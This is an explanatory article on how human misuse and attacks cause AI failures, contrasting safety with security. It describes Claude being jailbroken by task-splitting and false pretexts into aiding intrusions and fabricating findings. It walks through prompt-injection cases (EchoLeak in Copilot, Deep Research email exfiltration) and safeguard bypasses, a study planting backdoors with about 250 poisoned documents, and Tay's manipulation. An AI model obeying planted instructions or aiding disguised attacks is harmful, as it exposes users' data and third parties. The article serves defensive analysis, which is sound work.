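# Human misuse and exploitation as a source of AI failures: what safety and security engineering should cover

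## What do safety, security, misuse and failure mean for an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm because something in them works badly, or because a person uses them carelessly, uses them to hurt somebody, or attacks them. Engineers have long dealt with these problems in two separate fields. Safety engineering developed to deal with accidents, and security engineering to deal with people who intend to do damage. People disagree about whether that division suits AI. A fair part of the disagreement is about terminology, because researchers, regulators and companies use "safety", "security", "misuse" and "failure" in several senses.

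Suppose a hospital gives its nurses an assistant that reads a patient's chart and suggests a dose. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. It suggests a dose that is far too high, a nurse gives it, and the patient nearly dies.

The assistant may have misread the chart and lost a decimal point. It may have read the chart correctly, but a hurried nurse had pasted in the chart of the man in the next bed. Or someone may have planted text in the patient's record that the assistant treated as an instruction.

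The injury is the same in each case, but the fixes are very different. Retraining the model on more charts might correct the misreading, but it would not make the ward any less vulnerable to pasted charts or planted text.

All of these are failures in the broad sense that the system contributed to harm its designers meant, or should have meant, it to prevent, whether or not any component broke. Engineers often use "failure" more narrowly, for a part that stops doing its job. In that sense, the pasted chart involves no failure, since the software worked as it does every day. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that safety is typically not defined as the prevention of failures, because the link between an individual failure and an accident is not obvious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise uses "accidental" for any unintended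 harm, including harm from a system that carries out its assigned task effectively.

Safety means keeping a system from harming the people and things around it. Security means protecting the system, its data and its functions from people who try to subvert them. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting access, or monitoring how people use it.

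The pasted chart is also an example of a socio-technical failure, which arises from technology, people and organisations together. The ward was short of staff, the input box accepted any patient's chart, and nobody checked the dose a second time. The patient might have been fine if any one of these problems had been absent.

### Three ways for people to cause a failure

The nurse's slip is careless misuse: use outside the intended purpose or conditions, with no wish to do harm. (Lawmakers have a related term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for the misuse that a designer should expect from ordinary human behaviour.)

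The planted text is an attack on the system, a deliberate act that turns the system against its operator, its user or its own rules. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The nurse did nothing wrong and could not have known that the suggestion came, in effect, from a stranger.

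In a malicious-use version of the story, a staff member who wants to hurt the patient has the assistant write a convincing justification for a dose he knows is wrong. The assistant works as built and nobody has subverted it, but its proper user is using it to harm someone else.

One event can combine these kinds. If the assistant refuses to write the justification and the man finds a wording that gets past the refusal, he has used a jailbreak, an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its safeguards should block. The jailbreak is an attack on the system's rules, and its purpose is malicious use.

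Defending against deliberate acts requires a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. For the planted text, the hospital would have to ask who can write into a patient's record. The answer may include the patient, an outside clinic that sends letters, and an intruder with a stolen password, each of whom knows different things about the assistant. The hurried nurse does not fit such a profile, because she wants the right dose. The hospital can still predict her behaviour, but from workloads and screen layouts rather than motives.

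### The accident of 2016

Much of the vocabulary of technical AI safety goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which examines accidents in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The paper broadly defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results".

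"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example.

- **The designer gave the robot the wrong objective.** It knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean, or, if it earns its reward for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- **The objective is right but too costly to check often.** The robot should throw out litter and keep things that may belong to someone, yet it cannot ask the staff about every object on the floor.
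- **The objective is right and the learning goes wrong.** The robot tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carries habits from the office to a factory where they are dangerous.

This was useful at the time because it turned a discussion that had focused on superintelligent machines into problems that people could run experiments on. But the only people who matter in these scenarios are designers and bystanders, and nobody lies to the robot or sends it to hurt a colleague.

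Amodei and colleagues left those cases out knowingly. They list "security" (what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system) and "abuse" (how to prevent people from using such systems to attack or harm others) among the topics closely related to or overlapping with accidents. In a footnote, they explain that a criminal who tries to fool a face recognition system poses a security problem, while one who trains a hacking system to break into a website commits abuse. This is nearly the same as the distinction between an attack on the system and malicious use. They thought both topics were urgent and expected work on them to intersect fruitfully with their own.

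The exclusion of the hurried nurse's case is less obvious. Read broadly, the definition covers it, because the designer had a task in mind and the result was harmful and unexpected. But the same paper also gives a narrower definition, which traces accidents to a wrong objective, carelessness about the learning process, or other implementation errors, all of which are mistakes by the builder. The closest of the paper's five research problems is "distributional shift", in which a system receives inputs unlike those it learned from. Even that does not fit well, because the neighbour's chart is an ordinary chart. The error is in matching the chart to the bed, and the model has no information about the bed.

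*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three problems from the scheme with real deployments and looks for aspects that current frameworks do not adequately address.

### Sorting by intent

A newer paper, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), criticizes how often people use the two terms interchangeably, and proposes to keep "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for intentional attacks. It defines an AI system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines a system as secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations and so preserves their confidentiality, integrity and availability (roughly, secrets stay secret, nobody tampers, and the service keeps running).

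Their best argument for the split is an example about sending messages. Alice sends Bob a message $m$ over a noisy line that may corrupt a few characters. To help him detect this, she also sends a checksum, $S = \mathrm{CRC}(m)$, a short number that depends on the whole message. Bob receives a message $m'$, computes $\mathrm{CRC}(m')$ and compares it with $S$. If they differ, he knows the line has damaged the message. Random noise will very rarely change a message and leave the checksum matching.

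A forger, Eve, who controls the line between Alice and Bob can replace $m$ with her own message, compute its checksum, and send Bob both. Bob's comparison will succeed because the method of computing a checksum is public, so Eve can use it just as Alice does.

The remedy is a message authentication code, $S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$, which depends on both the message $m$ and a secret key $k$ that only Alice and Bob share. Eve can still alter the message, but without the key she cannot produce the code for the altered version, so Bob's check detects the change. A longer checksum would catch more noise but would not stop Eve, because she knows how to compute the checksum for her altered message.

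Suppose the hospital adds software that compares the name on the chart with the name assigned to the bed. This should catch nearly every chart pasted in for the wrong patient, but it won't catch text planted in the right patient's record, because the names match.

Lin and colleagues describe security as always involving an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. Here the asset is the integrity of the dose suggestion, the adversary is whoever wrote the planted text, and the vulnerability is that the model may treat text in a record as a command. For healthcare in general, they class diagnostic accuracy, bias and rare diseases as safety issues, and privacy, poisoned training data and device tampering as security issues. They don't claim that the two categories are independent. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car breaches its security and causes a crash, which is a safety failure.

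The staff member who wants to hurt the patient is harder to classify. His intent makes this a security concern, and Lin and colleagues list the deliberate use of chatbots to write disinformation or malicious code under security in their table of examples. But their formal definition of security refers to attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations, and he attacks none of these.

Other writers define safety and security differently. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as different objectives of protection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider notion of safety, under which a system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It limits security to resilience against technical interference, such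 as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, puts attacks and intentional harmful use in one category and unintentional failures in another, because it considers threat modelling and quality assurance different disciplines. *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), a set of slides for a Stanford course, defines AI safety as the umbrella term for all efforts to prevent AI from causing harm, but warns students that different communities use the term differently. The meaning of "this is a safety problem" therefore depends on who wrote it.

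### What people mean by misuse

"Misuse" is an even more confusing term, because in research on automation it has an established meaning that involves no ill will. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined it as over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. Lee and See (2004) use the word in the same sense in *Trust in Automation* and give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

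This older sense of misuse complicates the hospital example of the misread chart. The error looked like a pure technical fault, but a nurse still gave the drug. If she didn't check it because the assistant had been right for months, Parasuraman and Riley would call that misuse. The current term is automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues define as relying on automated systems without sufficient scrutiny of their output. Skipping the check is also careless misuse if the assistant's conditions of use require a human check.

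Parasuraman and Riley also define disuse and abuse. Disuse is the neglect of automation, often because of false alarms, as when nurses stop reading warnings after seeing too many pointless ones. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the machine. A hospital might do this by dropping the pharmacist's second check on the day the assistant arrives. They add that such abuse can promote misuse. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues instead used "abuse" for criminals' use of AI as a weapon.

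In current AI policy, misuse usually means malicious use. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, covers the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a powerful general-purpose model to harm public safety or national security, and excludes accidental harms in a note. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. This definition includes the malicious member of staff but not the hurried nurse. Read literally, it also excludes the planted text, because the person who planted it was not the user.

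Some writers use "misuse" in both senses. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety known as the Columbia Convening, distinguishes intentional misuse from cases in which users "unknowingly misuse the system". Lin and colleagues describe misuse "in a safety context", such as when a person relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice, and misuse "in a security context", where someone exploits the system on purpose. Two people could therefore agree that a developer must "prevent misuse" while one is thinking of warning labels and the other of stopping criminals. Where the difference matters, it is better to write "careless misuse" or "malicious use" than "misuse" alone.

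### Developers, deployers, users and everyone else

The developer builds the model, and the deployer offers it in a product. In the example, the deployer might be the software company that sells the assistant or the hospital that installs it. A firm that both develops and deploys the model can be called a "provider", a term some laws also use. The nurse is the user. The patient, who is harmed without having used the system, is an affected third party.

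In practice, these roles overlap. Bengio and colleagues count any organisation that designs, builds or adapts models or systems as a developer, so a hospital that retrains the assistant on its own charts becomes a developer.

The parties also know and control different things. NIST observes that the initial developer has the most insight into the model's design and baseline capabilities, can reduce risks early, and decides how the model first reaches others. Companies further down the chain choose the setting where it is used, and their own safeguards can raise or lower the risk they inherit. NIST lists users and the public last and gives them the task of reporting what they see.

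According to the same guidance, misuse risk depends not only on the model but also on malicious people's aims and resources, how companies build models into applications, and society's existing defences. In the hospital example, the developer may know how readily its model follows instructions in a document but not who can write into the records. The hospital probably knows who can write into the records but not how readily the model follows what they write. The patient may not know that an assistant helped choose the dose.

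## How do people exploit the design of an AI system?

The hospital's assistant reads charts and uses what it finds in them, so whoever planted the text in the patient's record did not have to break the assistant to exploit it. Much real exploitation works this way. A person notices something that a system does by design and feeds it the wrong material.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the public and repeated what people wrote to it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, took in instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw that researchers found before anyone is known to have exploited it. Researchers have also shown in their own experiments that a few hundred planted documents can corrupt a model that trains on open data. A group of spies reportedly got Anthropic's model Claude to help with computer break-ins by splitting up the work and lying about its purpose.

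### A chatbot that learned from strangers

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot built for research on conversation, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay wrote in the style of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay also had a much cruder feature that posted any message a user wrote after "repeat after me", according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016).

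Some users took advantage of this within hours. In a statement to eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*), a Microsoft spokesperson called it a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Tay first repeated what people sent it, then produced inflammatory posts of its own. Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. By then, although no component had broken, Tay had posted racist, sexist and xenophobic abuse to a large audience under the company's name.

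Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology and a short post-mortem. He wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions to make talking to it a positive experience. He said Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

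A product could pass those tests and still fail on its first day. People who join a user study mostly want a pleasant conversation too, so testing with a more diverse group of them reveals little about what a hostile crowd will do together. The tests had the same weakness as Alice's checksum, which could detect errors caused by noise but not tampering by Eve.

Tay's repeat feature let anyone publish through its public account, and its learning process did not adequately screen the users it learned from. Radio stations often air callers with a delay of a few seconds so that a producer can cut them off. Tay had filters, but evidently none that stopped strangers' words in this way before they were published.

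Current language models mostly avoid the fast version of this problem because developers set a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) before release and change them only in later training runs. A user who spends an evening typing slurs therefore does not alter what the model writes to the next person. But the public still supplies much of the training text, and the text a model receives from a user or a document still shapes its next answer.

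### Instructions and data in one channel

Tay published what strangers wrote. An assistant that reads email and files can go further and act on it.

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how probable each possible next token is:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t)$$

When the hospital's assistant answers a nurse, the sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ contains the software company's instructions, the nurse's question and the patient's chart. Developers can put markers between these parts and train the model to give the company's instructions more weight. But the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence, and no part of the model checks whether a sentence came from somebody entitled to give orders. The model only learns a tendency to favor the company's instructions, which the right wording can overcome.

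SQL injection is a similar, older security problem. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site asks for your surname and pastes whatever you type into a command. If you type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database may execute it. Attackers have used this to copy or alter entire databases.

SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query. The site sends the database a command with a blank for the visitor's surname, and sends the surname separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a surname, not as part of the command.

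Language models do not separate instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him. The model may do so even though the recruiter meant the CV as data, because the model processes everything it is given as text from which to predict more text.

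People are trying to defend against prompt injection by training models to favour real instructions, marking which passages are data, and building detectors for suspicious text. David C thinks some of these measures make attacks harder, but all of them try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

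His preferred comparison is with a "confused deputy", a program with extensive privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should assume it will sometimes be confused and limit the consequences.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, made this kind of exploitation concrete for many companies. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that the employee can open and adding the relevant ones to the model's input. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer questions about material that was not in its training data, and most of Copilot's value to an office depends on it.

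In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found that an outsider could exploit this with a single email. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. The employee did not have to open it, as SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. The attack began when the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned. Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions. It put confidential material into a web request, which the employee's own software then sent automatically.

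*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study that draws on public information and does not reproduce the attack, describes three defences Microsoft had in place that the researchers had to get past. A classifier that looked for injected instructions missed the email. A filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers did not recognise one way of writing a link. A list of approved destinations restricted where the software could send requests, but it included a Microsoft service that could relay the request to an outsider.

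Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. Microsoft said it knew of no attack on customers. The flaw's entry at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of somebody weaponising prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production. "Weaponising" seems a strong word for something that only researchers are known to have done, though they did it to a real product that thousands of companies used.

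Copilot had no boundary between what outsiders had written and what it could do with the employee's access. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft, even if the model is still as easy to fool.

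David C also likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Copilot could still summarise a stranger's email, but it could not search the company's files while processing the email, because the stranger has no right to search them.

Microsoft's fix for one attack on Copilot did not prevent a later one. In February 2024 a researcher had found another way to steal data from Copilot, using an email with injected instructions, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). That attack worked only if the victim clicked a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim had an attack that required no click.

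OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can browse the web and read a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how an email with invisible instructions could make Deep Research look up sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker. In this case the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have noticed it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public record of victims here either.

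### Training on open data

Even if a company keeps every stranger's email away from its assistant, the model may have been trained on hostile text before the company bought it.

Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting documents in that text to change what the model learns. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to notice the backdoor.

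Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, of a model's training data to poison it. This was fairly reassuring because bigger models train on more text, so poisoning them should have required an increasingly impractical number of documents.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained every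 combination three times, which made 72 models.

The researchers used a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it during the main phase of training, whereas many backdoors that do more harm can only be measured after further training. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns text a low probability. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

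With 100 documents the attack did not work. With 250 it worked on every size of model, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and the largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share of its data was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the smallest model the share was about 0.0035%, more than twenty times the share for the largest, yet the attack was about equally effective. If an attacker had needed 0.1% of the largest model's data, they would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

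Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text doesn't dilute the poison. They are less sure of the details, but the result held when they changed the set-up. In one experiment they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

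Another experiment tested an attack closer to one that could hurt people. The researchers took Meta's Llama 3.1, an already trained model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it further on examples of requests and answers. Some of these examples were poisoned to teach the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. An attacker would need access to the examples a developer uses at this stage, which often come from outside contractors, and nobody has thoroughly studied how feasible it is to get that access.

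These results are a good reason to measure poisoning by the number of documents rather than by their percentage of the training data. They do not show that someone can currently put a dangerous backdoor into a commercial model by publishing 250 web pages. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is easy to teach. More complicated behaviour might require more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the extensive further training that developers do before releasing a model. When they continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened.

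The design lacks a check on who wrote the training text and why. Developers filter their data, but a filter for quality or offensive content would not necessarily catch a document that is harmless apart from one association. Poisoning the web also looks practical. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Defenders have one advantage because the attacker has to commit first. Once the poisoned documents are in the data set, a developer can inspect the data and the finished model with methods the attacker did not know about.

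### Judging requests one at a time

A person doesn't need hidden text or poisoned documents if they can ask a model for help and get it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside the request. For example, a tester doing a routine check that a company ordered and a criminal preparing to attack that company can use the same words to ask for help finding weak points in its network.

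Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using its programming tool Claude Code to break into other organisations. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. The Chinese embassy in the US denied any involvement, according to the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*.

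The operators jailbroke Claude for malicious use. They built a software framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system or testing a password, and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be doing defensive testing.

Claude carried out the tasks. Anthropic says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. In at least one case, Claude extracted and sorted private data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and working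 out how to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. When Anthropic announced the case, it first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

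Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more modest account of Claude's autonomy in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part of the system. He estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, but he did not consider it fully automatic. The figure of 80 to 90 percent therefore seems to describe Claude's share of the work that remained after skilled people had built the framework.

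Outside experts had broader complaints. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could look for in their own systems, and that the methods were all off-the-shelf. Klein replied that the company had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe the attackers had got the models to do things nobody else can. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the whole thing a marketing stunt.

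These are good reasons to treat the 80 to 90 percent figure as a company's estimate about its own product, but they matter less for how the group got past Claude's safeguards. Splitting up a job and lying about its purpose would be a problem even if Claude had done only a third of the work. The account of how the group got past the safeguards also comes only from Anthropic, though it doesn't make the company look good.

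Nothing checked whether the operators had permission to test the systems they named, and the model did not evaluate each task in light of all the others. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts. Looking across many requests caught what the individual refusals had missed, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

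### What it would cost to remove the feature

The cases only partly support the idea that people exploit exactly the features that make a system useful, and that every fix therefore makes the system worse.

Microsoft could have dropped Tay's "repeat after me" feature with little loss, but learning from the public was the purpose of the project, so removing that would have made it a different experiment.

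Blocking one route for leaking data can take little effort and leave an assistant just as useful. Copilot continued to read people's email after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, and customers did not have to do anything. *Trust No AI* notes that Amazon closed a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. The underlying weakness is harder to address without making the assistant less useful. Microsoft reportedly introduced options that keep external messages out of Copilot's input in some situations, but Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information. An assistant that ignored all external email would be of little use to someone who works with customers by email.

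Poisoning fits the pattern less well, because a developer would lose nothing by deleting the 250 poisoned documents. But those documents are hard to find in a data set as big as 155 million documents of that length. The developer could use only sources it has vetted, but would then give up much of the breadth that makes these models capable.

Anthropic argues that the skills GTG-1002 used are also crucial for defence, and says that its own investigators relied on Claude to analyse the evidence. The company has an interest in saying so, but a model that refused all security testing would be useless to the people who protect networks. Checking who is asking, or watching for patterns across requests, leaves the model's abilities intact, but adds friction and reduces privacy for honest customers.

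As of 2026, Tay is offline, and the individual flaws in Copilot and Deep Research have been fixed. David C says the general weakness behind those flaws remains, and he advises against using a language model where a system's security cannot tolerate the leftover risk. For poisoning, the main open question is still whether a backdoor planted on the open web would survive a commercial developer's later training.

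The clearest new evidence shows that people can still use AI systems maliciously. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and has since updated its detection systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to around 200 of its customer organisations. Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying* reports that they also obtained more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, and that Anthropic said AI agents had done nearly all of the work.

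Anthropic chose these cases because they were novel, and it can only count the operations it catches, so the cases are weak evidence of how common such operations are. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* adds that only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because the newer safeguards work better, because fewer attackers had access to those models, or because the cheaper ones were good enough.

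## Can real incidents be sorted into misuse and malfunction?

Researchers who want to know how much AI harm begins with misuse have to look beyond one company's records to public incident databases, and their estimates differ considerably. In a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, misuse was the main failure in 22 percent. In a study of 874 incidents of all kinds, it played a part in at least 31 percent and possibly as many as 59 percent. The two studies covered different incidents, and they also used different definitions of misuse and different rules on whether to record more than one cause.

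### What the databases record

The public submits reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them and group them into incidents. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents based on 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories about AI. A third database, AIAAIC, covers controversies about algorithms and automation as well as AI.

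Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined all three. They checked whether the OECD's stories described actual harm that AI had contributed to, merged duplicates, and were left with 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. More than two thirds came from the OECD's monitor.

An incident can be listed in these databases even if no one has determined whether misuse occurred. The AI Incident Database requires only an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system "is implicated". The OECD's definition covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of AI, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

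Someone has to work out the cause of an incident afterwards, often from a news story. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to identify trends but not to pin down causes. If a newspaper reported that a hospital's AI had suggested a near-fatal dose, a researcher might be unable to tell whether the AI misread the chart, a user pasted in the wrong one, or someone planted text for the AI to read.

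### Who acted, and did they expect the result?

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), perhaps the most prominent scheme for classifying causes is the one in the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It descends from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of the ways AI could become dangerous.

In *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a coder records whether a human or an AI system caused each risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The case of the nurse who pastes in the wrong chart would be coded as human, unintentional and post-deployment. Deliberately poisoning a model's training data would be coded as human, intentional and pre-deployment.

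Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a risk can be intentional even if nobody wants to hurt anyone. For example, if a company knowingly put half its staff out of work by automating their jobs, the job losses would count as intentional. An AI system can also cause an intentional risk.

The repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and Slattery and colleagues had enough information to code the causes of 1,480. They attribute 42 percent to AI systems and 38 percent to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks make up 35 percent each, and the sources don't clearly specify the intention for the rest. Sixty-two percent arise after deployment, 13 percent arise before it, and the remaining 25 percent span both or have no clear time.

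The 35 percent figure for intentional risks is a share of the risks described in reports and papers, whether or not they have ever happened, so it does not measure how much AI harm is deliberate. Each warning counts once, whether it is about AI-designed weapons or bad advice from chatbots, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are. The figures show that writers on AI risk give roughly equal attention to intended and unintended outcomes. MIT also applies the causal scheme to real incidents in its separate AI Incident Tracker, so anyone who quotes an "MIT figure" should check which of the two it comes from.

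### Incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI was materially involved and at least one affected person was under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Some of the incidents carried a credible risk of harm, but the reports couldn't confirm that the harm had fully happened.

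Two members of the team coded the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. They gave each incident one primary failure, the one most directly implicated in the harm. The results were:

| Primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How organisations deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% |
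| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Malicious use accounts for 228 of the 297 misuse cases. The rest are undisclosed use or use outside the system's proper scope.

Misuse cases therefore outnumber technical failures, but the first group is much larger than either. A typical case in that group is My AI, a chatbot that Snap added in 2023 to an app with many young users. It discussed age-inappropriate topics with people using accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues blame the decision to offer it in that setting more than a defect in the model.

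The coding is less reliable than the percentages suggest. On a sample of 150 incidents, the two coders' agreement about the failure had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.8 before they draw firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional.

They had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, and violations of social norms from violations of regulations. Both distinctions fall within one row of the table, so the row totals may be somewhat more reliable than 0.67 suggests, although Jiao and colleagues don't report agreement by row.

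The 447 cases of sexualised images and sexual exploitation are a bigger worry. Only 100 of them have malicious use as their primary failure, so Jiao and colleagues conclude that controls on misuse alone would miss most of these incidents. But that depends on what the primary code leaves out. In 2023, students at a Spanish school used a commercial app to make fake nude images of their classmates, and the coders chose malicious use. Presumably, in some of the other 347 cases, someone also made or shared images deliberately, but the coders gave the primary code to the company that made this easy. A control on misuse might have stopped some of those cases too.

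### Letting an incident have several causes

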